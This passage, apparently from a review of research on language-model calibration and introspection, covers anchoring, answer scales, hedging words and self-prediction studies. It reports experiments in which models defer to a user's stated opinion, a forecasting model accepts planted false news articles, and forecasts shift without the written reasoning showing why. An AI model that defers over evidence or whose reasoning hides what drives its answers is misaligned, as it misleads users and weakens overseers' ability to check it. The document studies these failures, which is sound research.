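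A user's remark that "I think it will rain" is harder to classify because it can be evidence about the weather. If users say this before 60% of wet days and 40% of dry ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a 40% chance of rain should rise to 50%. So a change in the model's stated probability after the remark is a fault only if it is larger than the remark justifies.

### Random numbers and arbitrary labels

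Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several current models on both kinds of change. All the models, even the small open-weight Qwen3-8B, came close to the correct answers on problems that stated a base rate and the accuracy of a test. For instance, if 10% of machines are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones, a flagged machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. But when Jhang turned such problems into short stories, Qwen3-8B missed the correct probability by 30 percentage points on average and the older GPT-4o mini by 11. There were only four stories, so these averages are rough.

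Jhang also tested *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. For each of 50 factual quantities, the prompts first gave a figure 1.5 times too high or too low, labelled as the output of a random-number generator, and then asked for the model's estimate. If the true value is 300, the two anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 450 and 200 has an anchoring index of 1, and a model that gives the same answer both times has an index of 0. Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so it nearly repeated the anchors. GPT-OSS-120B had an index of 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also barely affected.

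The questions were about quantities, not probabilities, and the stronger models may have resisted the anchors because they had already learned the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many correctly in a preliminary round that Jhang left it out of the formal test. But a firm estimate seems to protect against an anchor even when the estimate is wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, and shifted toward the anchors when they were right but unsure. This suggests that the anchor competes with something the model already holds.

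In a further experiment that did ask for probabilities, Jhang described 32 everyday decisions and asked how likely it was that one of two options was better for the person concerned. In some prompts, one option carried a label such as "default", and the prompt explained that the label had been assigned at random. In others, an adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended one option. Jhang found no reliable effect of the random labels in the formal tests, while the advice moved every model's probability by more than five percentage points. This is roughly how a credence should behave. But the prompt said outright that the labels were random, so a model could pass by following a simple rule to ignore anything random.

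Whether information is relevant can also depend on the question. Someone who knows how a story ended should give that ending a probability of 100%, but should ignore that knowledge when asked how likely the ending looked beforehand. People find this hard and overestimate how predictable the ending was, which is called *hindsight bias*. When Jhang told models to set the outcome aside, four of the six configurations gave slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been given it. Removing that instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers by about four points. The models may have been overcorrecting for a bias described in their training data, but the stories were public, so the models may also have already seen them, and Jhang doesn't settle on a cause.

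### A user's opinion

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of each prompt to separate the effect of evidence from that of deference. One gave no opinion, one said that a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, and one said "I believe" it would. The models stated probabilities for how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether it was acceptable in a given country. The table gives the average change in log-odds from the version without an opinion, and what each change would do to a probability of 40%.

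| Model | Change, stranger's opinion | 40% becomes | Change, user's opinion | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | 42% | +0.15 | 44% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.18 | 44% | +0.29 | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | 48% | +0.40 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 38% | +0.55 | 54% |
| Mistral (7B) | +0.26 | 46% | +0.64 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 39% | +1.16 | 68% |

The two Llama models are the clearest cases of deference. The smaller one gave no weight to a stranger's opinion but treated the user's as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. GPT-4o mini moved almost as much for a stranger as for the user, so most of its change looks like ordinary updating on what people think. A user might know more about the situation than a stranger does, which could justify some difference in how much a model moves, but hardly one as large as the Llama models showed.

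Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the other probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, and used them to calculate what it should have answered given the evidence. Without anyone's opinion in the prompt, the typical gap between this figure and the model's answer was between 0.20 and 0.45. Adding the user's opinion changed the average gap by no more than 0.06. It widened the gap where the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and often narrowed it where the model had reacted too little. Deference to the user therefore accounted for little of the incoherence in these models, which are small or old by current standards.

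Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when models defer to users, they are mostly treating the user's claim as evidence but weighting it badly. They gave four newer models multiple-choice questions and a claim that a particular wrong option was correct. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which would be surprising if it deferred in order to please the user.

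The models still gave more weight to the user's word than to a neutral third party's. The models that resisted users also resisted good evidence. On a mix of questions where the suggestion was right and where it was wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference in smaller open-weight models, which also made the models respond less to corrections from reliable sources.

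These experiments measured whether a model changed its answer, which does not show how far its probability moved. A drop from 51% to 49% changes the answer, but a much larger drop from 99% to 60% does not. Still, the shared weights suggest that training a model to keep the user's tone from affecting its stated probabilities may also make them less responsive to evidence.

### Wording and format

Rewording a prompt is a weaker test than it seems, because two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. For example, being told that a newspaper *reported* a minister's resignation is weaker evidence than being told that the minister resigned. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines how such differences affect a model's updates. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) recommends testing with negation because a statement and its negation have a known logical relation.

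Jhang used a version of this idea in which the correct answer can be calculated. Suppose 60% of patients are in group A, where treatment succeeds half the time, and 40% are in group B, where it succeeds 40% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 46%. A second prompt gives the failure rates instead (50% and 60%) and still asks about success. Any difference between the two answers is a framing effect. In one experiment the models gave several candidate probabilities, and asking them to attach a weight to each one increased the framing effect by 3.9 percentage points. This happened because the request changed which candidates the models wrote. The weights themselves made little difference, since weighted and unweighted averages of the same candidates were almost equal.

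The answer format can affect the stated probability even when the prompt makes the correct answer clear. GPT-OSS-120B was told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so it should have answered 100%. Its average error was about 11 points larger when it had to give five weighted estimates than when it had to give one.

Small differences in the text also affect confidence in answers. Kim and Kang asked five open-weight models to rate answers by writing only a probability. When a quiz question had several accepted forms of the answer, the models gave the reference form 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that these models responded at least as much to how an answer was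 written as to whether it was true. The reference form was usually the one the model itself would have used, so the ratings may partly reflect familiarity.

The same study helps explain why researchers disagree about whether stated or token-based confidence is better calibrated. The token score of a fixed answer depends heavily on the prompt, so the comparison between the two measures does too. Their difference in ECE averaged 0.304 under a bare question, and changing the prompt changed it by 0.287. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this reversed which measure looked better. Most of the effect came from the instructions in the prompt, and little came from where the answer began. A study's finding that one measure is better may therefore be a result of the prompt it used.

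### Answer scales and round numbers

Models use few of the 101 numbers on the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence reports. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 for 42% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

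Models give the same number to answers with quite different chances of being right. This is a bigger problem than rounding itself, since rounding a credence to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 2.5 points.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. With a range of 0 to 73, only 15 of the 74 possible answers are multiples of five, yet GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five 77% of the time. With a range of 3 to 38, a small Qwen model put 21% of its answers well outside the range. With a range of 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out. A 90 on that scale expresses a different level of confidence from a 90 on the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, because it is three-quarters of the way up the first and nine-tenths of the way up the second.

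A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model Dai and Wang tested. They measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, where 1 means no information was lost. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But when Jhang asked for probabilities that follow from figures in a story, models using shorter scales made larger errors overall, although they copied the story's percentages less often.

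This is weak evidence about what a model has stored. A preference for 95 could arise in the last step, when the network turns an estimate into text, wherever the estimate came from. People with good credences also say "90%" more often than "87%".

### Words such as "likely"

A model might avoid some of these problems by using words instead of numbers. This would work if "likely" expressed about the same degree of confidence each time the model used it, even if people mean a different degree by the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. When a model wrote a sentence with an expression such as "it is likely that", Liu and Cohan sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. For each set of questions, they averaged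 these shares to get the confidence that goes with each expression.

Within one set, the averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors from 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's expressions looked unusually stable, with an error of only 0.12 across sets, because they all went with nearly the same level of confidence, so a reader can learn little from them about how confident the model is.

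Most models seemed to order their expressions consistently across sets of questions, in large part because sentences without a hedge were counted as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between the orderings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models could distinguish a hedged claim from an unhedged one but did not reliably use "likely" and "possibly" for different levels of confidence.

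People's use of such words also depends on context, since a "likely" shower is more probable than a "likely" earthquake. Similarly, the same expression from GPT-5 tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. So the model may still have an underlying estimate despite the instability, but a reader can't recover it from the word.

### The same reasoning in a longer prompt

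The cues so far had some connection to the question or the answer, but Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used unrelated text. They took written solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, cut off the last 64 tokens of each, and asked the model how confident it was in the solution so far. Then they put the same problem and partial solution after a stretch of Shakespeare's plays.

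The model gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of the solutions when it saw the problem alone, 68% when 128 tokens of irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays came first, and 90% when 16,000 tokens did. The share rose more for solutions the model had originally written after the Shakespeare text, from 41% to 85%. Putting earlier, unrelated problems in the same conversation instead of the plays also raised the ratings.

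The model's confidence rose even though it was not treating Shakespeare's plays as evidence. Its reasoning either left the plays out or dismissed them as irrelevant. This makes the result more troubling than the one with Jhang's arbitrary labels, which current models could identify as arbitrary and then ignore.

Longer prompts also made the model quicker to stop reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from where they had cut it off, it finished reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% with the long text. It also wrote words such as "but" and "maybe" less often with the long text. This fits Kumaran's suggestion that stated confidence largely measures readiness to commit to an answer. The higher confidence was probably not justified, since other models solved fewer olympiad problems when the prompt contained irrelevant text. GPT-OSS-120B solved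 74% without that text and 64% with it.

### A forecasting model and its sources

Most of these studies measured confidence in answers to settled questions, but Sarfati and colleagues studied forecasts by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. A typical prompt contains a question about a future event, some background, up to five news articles and an explanation that the Brier score will determine the model's reward. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that it is correct.

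The probability is therefore the model's confidence in its answer, but it comes close to a credence about the world. If the model answers that a court hearing will take place at Westminster Magistrates' Court and gives this a probability of 0.7, a coherent forecaster who gave the same answer and probability would also have a credence of 0.7 that the hearing will be there. The model gives no probabilities for the other courts.

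The smaller, specially trained model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts that it put at about 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 only 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated than the stated numbers but ranked forecasts no better. Because it had learned from the outcomes of many forecasts, a correction curve fitted to the same outcomes might have improved the stated numbers about as much. In GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model without the special training, the probe ranked forecasts better than the stated numbers did (0.783 against 0.691), so that model's stated confidence loses information that no correction curve could restore.

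Raising the temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6 made the model's repeated answers to a question agree less. Its average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%, so the stated number did not reflect how consistently the model would give the same answer.

#### Removing real articles

The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt to test whether the written reasoning shows what a forecast depends on. They ran each prompt three times and compared the average stated probability with and without the article. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between two runs of the same prompt. Across all removals, the change in the probability and the change in the reasoning were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.22).

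Sarfati and colleagues conclude that articles often influence a forecast without visibly changing the written reasoning. But some of the 460 changes may be noise, because an average of three runs is not very stable. If the stated probability varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, chance alone would produce about 460 changes of that size, and we would not expect the reasoning to change with them. Their measure of change in the reasoning also compares only the words and characters of the texts, so it could miss a single altered sentence that mattered.

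An internal probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of the 107 cases. This suggests that the network's internal estimate shifted too, but it doesn't rule out noise, because random differences between runs would also move the probe and the stated number together.

#### Inserting false ones

The researchers then added one misleading article, written by another language model, to each of 489 prompts. The forecaster relied on the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions. On 15%, it mentioned the article but did not rely on it. It relied on the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

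A forecaster with an excellent model of the world would still change its probability a lot in response to a report if it treated the source as reliable. So a forecaster that accepts almost anything in the prompt isn't necessarily building its number from the prompt. Suppose it gives Westminster a probability of 0.7, and an article in the prompt then reports that the hearing has moved to another court. If it treats such a report as 20 times more likely when the move is real than when it isn't, its probability for Westminster should fall to about 0.10. The mistake would be setting the figure of 20 too high. Training may have encouraged this mistake, because the forecaster learned from prompts full of retrieved news, in which planted articles were presumably rare.

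The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the false articles were all meant to be convincing. A better test would vary the source of a fixed claim, as Shapira and colleagues did, and separately vary how well the claim fits the way courts work. If an article that reads like ordinary news moves a London terrorism case to a county court in Cornwall, a model that relies on surface cues should accept the change, while a model with knowledge of how hearings are arranged should resist it.

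### Confidence before reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning produces the probability that the model states. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster to answer immediately, and compared these answers with its normal forecasts.

Confidence was almost the same with and without written reasoning. On the main set of test questions, average confidence in the two conditions had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning did not consistently raise or lower confidence. On two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it on just 4% of questions.

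This is good evidence that the forecaster's confidence is mostly determined by the end of the prompt, before it writes any reasoning. In the smaller forecaster, a probe at that point could rank forecasts about as well as one placed later.

The immediate answer matched the model's most common normal answer on only 67% of the questions. On the other third, the model switched answers while its confidence apparently changed little. If it gives Westminster 0.6 without reasoning and another court 0.6 after reasoning, the numbers can't both come from one credence distribution, since they add up to 1.2. The reasoning might have changed the distribution, but it would be a coincidence if the new top answer regularly had the same probability as the old one. A simpler explanation is that the number depends more on the question, such as how hard it looks or how much the articles help, than on the particular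 event the model has picked. Comparing confidence on just the questions where the answer changed would test this.

The result also doesn't rule out that the model constructs its probability from context, because the forced answer comes after the whole prompt, including the articles. The smaller forecaster was right between 86% and 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and between 26% and 33% when none did. A network could therefore predict its own success quite well by checking whether the articles contain an obvious candidate, without any model of courts, elections or football. If it made that check before writing any reasoning, its confidence would be as fixed in advance as if it came from a stored model of the world.

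## Whether a model knows more about its own uncertainty than an outside reader

Anyone who reads the same articles as a forecasting model could predict its confidence if that confidence depends mainly on whether an article mentions an obvious candidate. An outsider should predict it less well than the model does if it also depends on something specific to the network, such as how firmly training fixed a fact in its weights. To test this, researchers give a second system the same text and compare its predictions about the model with the model's predictions about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, calls the idea that a model can predict itself better than an outsider can the *privileged access* hypothesis.

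An outsider can also do well by knowing more about the subject, just as a history teacher can often spot a mistake that a pupil misses. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports this effect in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The researchers trained each model to predict which of its own and the other's answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. When the researchers hid the answers, which made Qwen's greater knowledge less useful for checking them, the two models predicted Llama's successes about equally well. They also predicted Qwen's successes about equally well, so neither model had a noticeable advantage in predicting itself.

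### Confabulation in people

Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements. When asked for a reason, people name a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and mistake it for something they observed in themselves.

In an experiment that Nisbett and Nancy Bellows published the same year, participants read a woman's job application and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The experimenters varied details of the application, such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee at an interview, to measure how much each detail affected the ratings. Participants then estimated how much each detail had influenced them, while observers who had not read the application guessed how much such details would influence someone.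 The participants' estimates closely resembled the observers' guesses. Both groups were fairly accurate about the intelligence ratings but mostly wrong about the others.

The participants' accuracy about intelligence isn't evidence of privileged access, because the observers were accurate too. Presumably everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. A language model's stated confidence could be accurate for a similar reason.

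### A second model reads the reasoning

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested whether a model can read its confidence from an internal state or has to write out possible answers first. The researchers gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding "Wait," when the model was about to stop too early.

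Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). The AUROC rose to 0.80 within 500 tokens of reasoning and reached 0.88 with more. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

Reasoning also changed many of the answers, especially in mathematics, so the factual questions are a cleaner test. On these, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. This AUROC was close to the 0.89 that Podolak and Verma got from *semantic entropy*. To calculate semantic entropy, they sampled ten short answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups.

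Podolak and Verma then showed DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which listed the possible answers and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. A more even spread of probabilities indicated more uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o mini's estimates achieved an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no direct sense of its uncertainty and has to bring it out by writing.

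A user who can see the reasoning may therefore gain little from the number at the end. But the conclusion about the model's internal state is too strong. The rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. DeepSeek's number could contain information that GPT-4o mini's estimate lacks. We could check whether the two measures together predict correctness better than GPT-4o mini's estimate alone.

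GPT-4o mini may also have had an advantage because its prompt required it to include the correct answer among the options, even if DeepSeek had never mentioned it. If GPT-4o mini recognised that answer as correct and gave it some probability, its uncertainty would have increased on the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

DeepSeek's reasoning may contain reports of an internal state, since the instructions told the model to keep reconsidering its confidence as it reasoned. When asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, it wrote that it was "pretty sure" of Cambridge, considered and rejected Oxford, and then stated 95%. If an internal signal caused it to write "pretty sure", GPT-4o mini was reading a report of that signal. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which a model becomes less confident only because it has written down several alternatives.

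In this reasoning model, the finished text contained about as much information on whether the answer was right as the stated number did. This doesn't show where the information came from. Not every model needs to write out its reasoning first, since the forecaster stated almost the same confidence when it had to answer immediately as it did after reasoning.

### Describing the spread of possible answers

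In *SelfReflect* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues asked models to describe all the answers they might give and how likely each one was. If a model usually names Barton as Australia's first prime minister but sometimes names Deakin, a faithful summary would include both names, with Barton as the more likely answer.

To score a summary, the researchers sampled 50 answers to the question from the model at a temperature of 1. They took another answer and hid one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". A judge, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the missing word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading only the summary. In the paper's illustration, the judge gives Barton 78% and Deakin 18% after reading the answers, and 70% and 28% after reading the summary.

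The score is the distance between the two predictions, roughly the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other (0.10 in the illustration). The researchers averaged it over many hidden words and 3,000 questions. A faithful summary scores close to zero. In 93% of the comparisons in a check, a good summary scored lower than one that left out some possibilities or details.

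The table gives the scores of five of the 20 models.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Unaided summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.096 | – | 0.108 | 0.090 |

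These models would have done at least as well by giving only their most likely answer. A few smaller models did slightly better than that baseline. After training on 10,000 good summaries, Qwen3 8B improved only on the questions it had trained on.

Qwen2.5 72B's summaries only weakly reflected how varied its sampled answers were. They listed several possibilities 85% of the time when the answers disagreed, and about two-thirds of the time when the answers all agreed.

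Nearly all the models did better when shown 10 or 20 of their own sampled answers, but an outside reader can summarise those answers too. On one set of questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's answers scored 0.090 and the model scored 0.088, so the model had hardly any advantage over people who could see its answers.

Kirchhof and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of answers a model would give if asked repeatedly. The 70/30 sampling experiment with GPT-4o showed that this spread can be a poor guide to what a model can describe. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries after reasoning included the true answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for its most likely answer. Listing more possibilities makes it easier to include the true answer, but the higher rate still suggests that some of the extra possibilities were sensible. The experiment shows that models are poor at describing what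 they would say, which is different from lacking reasonable credences about the answer.

This may also explain why reasoning made DeepSeek's summaries worse here but improved its stated confidence in Podolak and Verma's study. Writing down an alternative can be a useful sign of doubt even if the model would never give that alternative as its answer.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On kinds of prompts that neither model had seen in training, Llama predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. In the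 reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being more capable.

Another of their results bears more directly on uncertainty. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated self-prediction would also be "a" 70% of the time. Llama was trained only on its most likely responses, with no information about how likely they were. Even so, its average error in predicted frequencies on a task about animals fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

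Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why the models did badly at predicting properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

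Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model could predict itself best without observing its internal state, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Similarly, your guess about what most people would do is likely to fit you better than it fits a stranger. They tested 21 open-weight models, including pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each model judged which of two sentences was better English. The researchers compared the strength of its preference with the difference between the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and with the same difference for each of the other models.

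The models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, as they should have if the judgements drew on those probabilities. The correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with random strings of words, where the models had no right answer to agree on.

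These models were not specially trained to predict their own behavior, whereas Binder and colleagues' models did poorly until they were. Perhaps models can learn to use information about themselves that they don't normally report.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models have privileged information about their own correctness. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's on the same question. Over all the questions taken together, using the model's own activity gave little or no advantage.

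The researchers suspected this was because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, matching on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma and Llama match on 80% of questions, a perfect predictor of Gemma's successes is also right about Llama 80% of the time, without any information specific to Llama. So the researchers also tested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% in every factual comparison, but none in mathematics.

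This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, since any sign that Gemma knows the answer is now misleading about Llama. So the 5% is probably an overestimate of how much a model's own activity adds. Still, we would not expect this disadvantage unless the activity contained information specific to each model, such as whether it can recall a particular fact.

Other recent results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour or each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer helps predict that model's other answers more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. This was true even when the different model was stronger. But the two models came from different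 families, so the result is open to Song and colleagues' objection about similarity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

### Temperature reports and injected concepts

Whether a report counts as introspection also depends on the definition. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes an undemanding one, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

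In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of someone who wakes up, sees a thermometer reading taken while they slept, and reports a fever. The person's body temperature caused the report, but it doesn't meet this standard because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

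In a repeat of the temperature test, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, and they reported a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and they did no better than guessing on either task.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out outside clues by changing the network's internal activity. Lindsey told Claude models in the prompt that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them. On some trials, Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activity, then asked whether it noticed anything. The models detected some injections and rarely reported one when there was none, though Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

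The text alone could not reveal an injection, so the models' reports must have depended on their internal activity. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could succeed by detecting only that something is unusual. They added trials with no injection but with a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections much as Lindsey described, often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing "injection", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

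### Why the internal evidence and the outside-reader evidence can both hold

The swapping experiments in Gemma showed that a signal cached after the answer influences the confidence rating. This is compatible with the finding that outsiders often predict a model's reliability as well as the model does, because a rating can be read out from an internal signal even if an outsider could have predicted it.

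Suppose a network forms an internal estimate of 0.8 when the names in a question are common and 0.4 when they are rare, then states that estimate as a percentage. If a researcher changes the internal 0.8 to 0.4, the network writes 40%, so the stated number is a readout of the internal estimate. But an outsider who has noticed the rule can predict the original 80% from the question alone.

Singh and colleagues found a real case like this when they re-examined an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Its prompts contradicted facts the model had learned, for example by presenting Rome as the capital of France. The experimenters measured how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the learned answer and sorted the results into three levels. After seeing 30 examples, Llama 3 70B correctly predicted its own level 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%, compared with 33% for random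 guessing. Injecting a direction for the false answer changed these predictions in the expected way, which seemed to show that the models could observe their internal state.

But a simple classifier that saw only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the levels correctly 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The classifier had an advantage over the models because it had trained on several hundred examples, but its success still shows that the names contain enough information to do the task, perhaps because they indicate how often each place appears in text. The models' predictions could therefore respond to an internal intervention and still contain only information that an outsider could work out.

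On Ashuach and colleagues' factual questions, a network may contain information that an outside reader lacks, but that information may never affect its stated confidence. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could have a second model predict Gemma's cached signal from the same question and answer, then subtract that prediction from the signal. If the remainder still influenced Gemma's rating and helped predict whether the answer was right, the rating would contain information about Gemma's reliability that the second model could not get from the text.

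Researchers can avoid ties that come from shared training data by giving a model knowledge that the outsider can't have. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a classification problem. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, an outsider could not have guessed them from the question.

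The same method could test credences about the world. Researchers could train a model on daily weather records for an invented town, without ever stating how often it rains there, and then ask it for the chance of rain on a June day. A second model, not trained on the records, would have only the wording of the question to use. If only the first model's answer matched the records, that model must have drawn on something stored in its weights.

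## Getting calibrated estimates from a language model

Researchers haven't settled where a model's stated probabilities come from, but each hypothesis suggests a way to get better estimates. If the weights hold a generative model, asking many related questions should help, because each answer gives more information about the same distribution. If the network forms a good estimate and then distorts it while writing the number, correcting the number should help more than asking again. If the network builds the number from the prompt, the prompt's contents matter most.

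Suppose a head teacher wants to know in March whether a builder will finish the school's new roof by 1 September. There are tables of averages for rain in June, but not for this roof. The figures about the roof below are invented.

### Repeating and rewording the question

The head teacher describes the project in three separate conversations and asks how likely the builder is to finish by 1 September. The model answers 80%, 75% and 80%. In three more conversations, she gives the same description but asks how likely the work is to run past that date. The model answers 35%, 30% and 30%, which implies 65%, 70% and 70% for finishing on time. The six estimates for finishing on time average 73%. If she had used only the first wording, she would have settled on about 78% and not noticed that the two wordings gave averages ten percentage points apart.

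Sampling six short answers takes very little compute, but averaging them removes only the variation between them, which is often small. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reconsider its confidence in a fixed answer several times and averaged the results. The Brier score improved only modestly, because the model mostly gave similar numbers each time. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the answers share, such as the Bayesian Sampler's pull towards 0.5.

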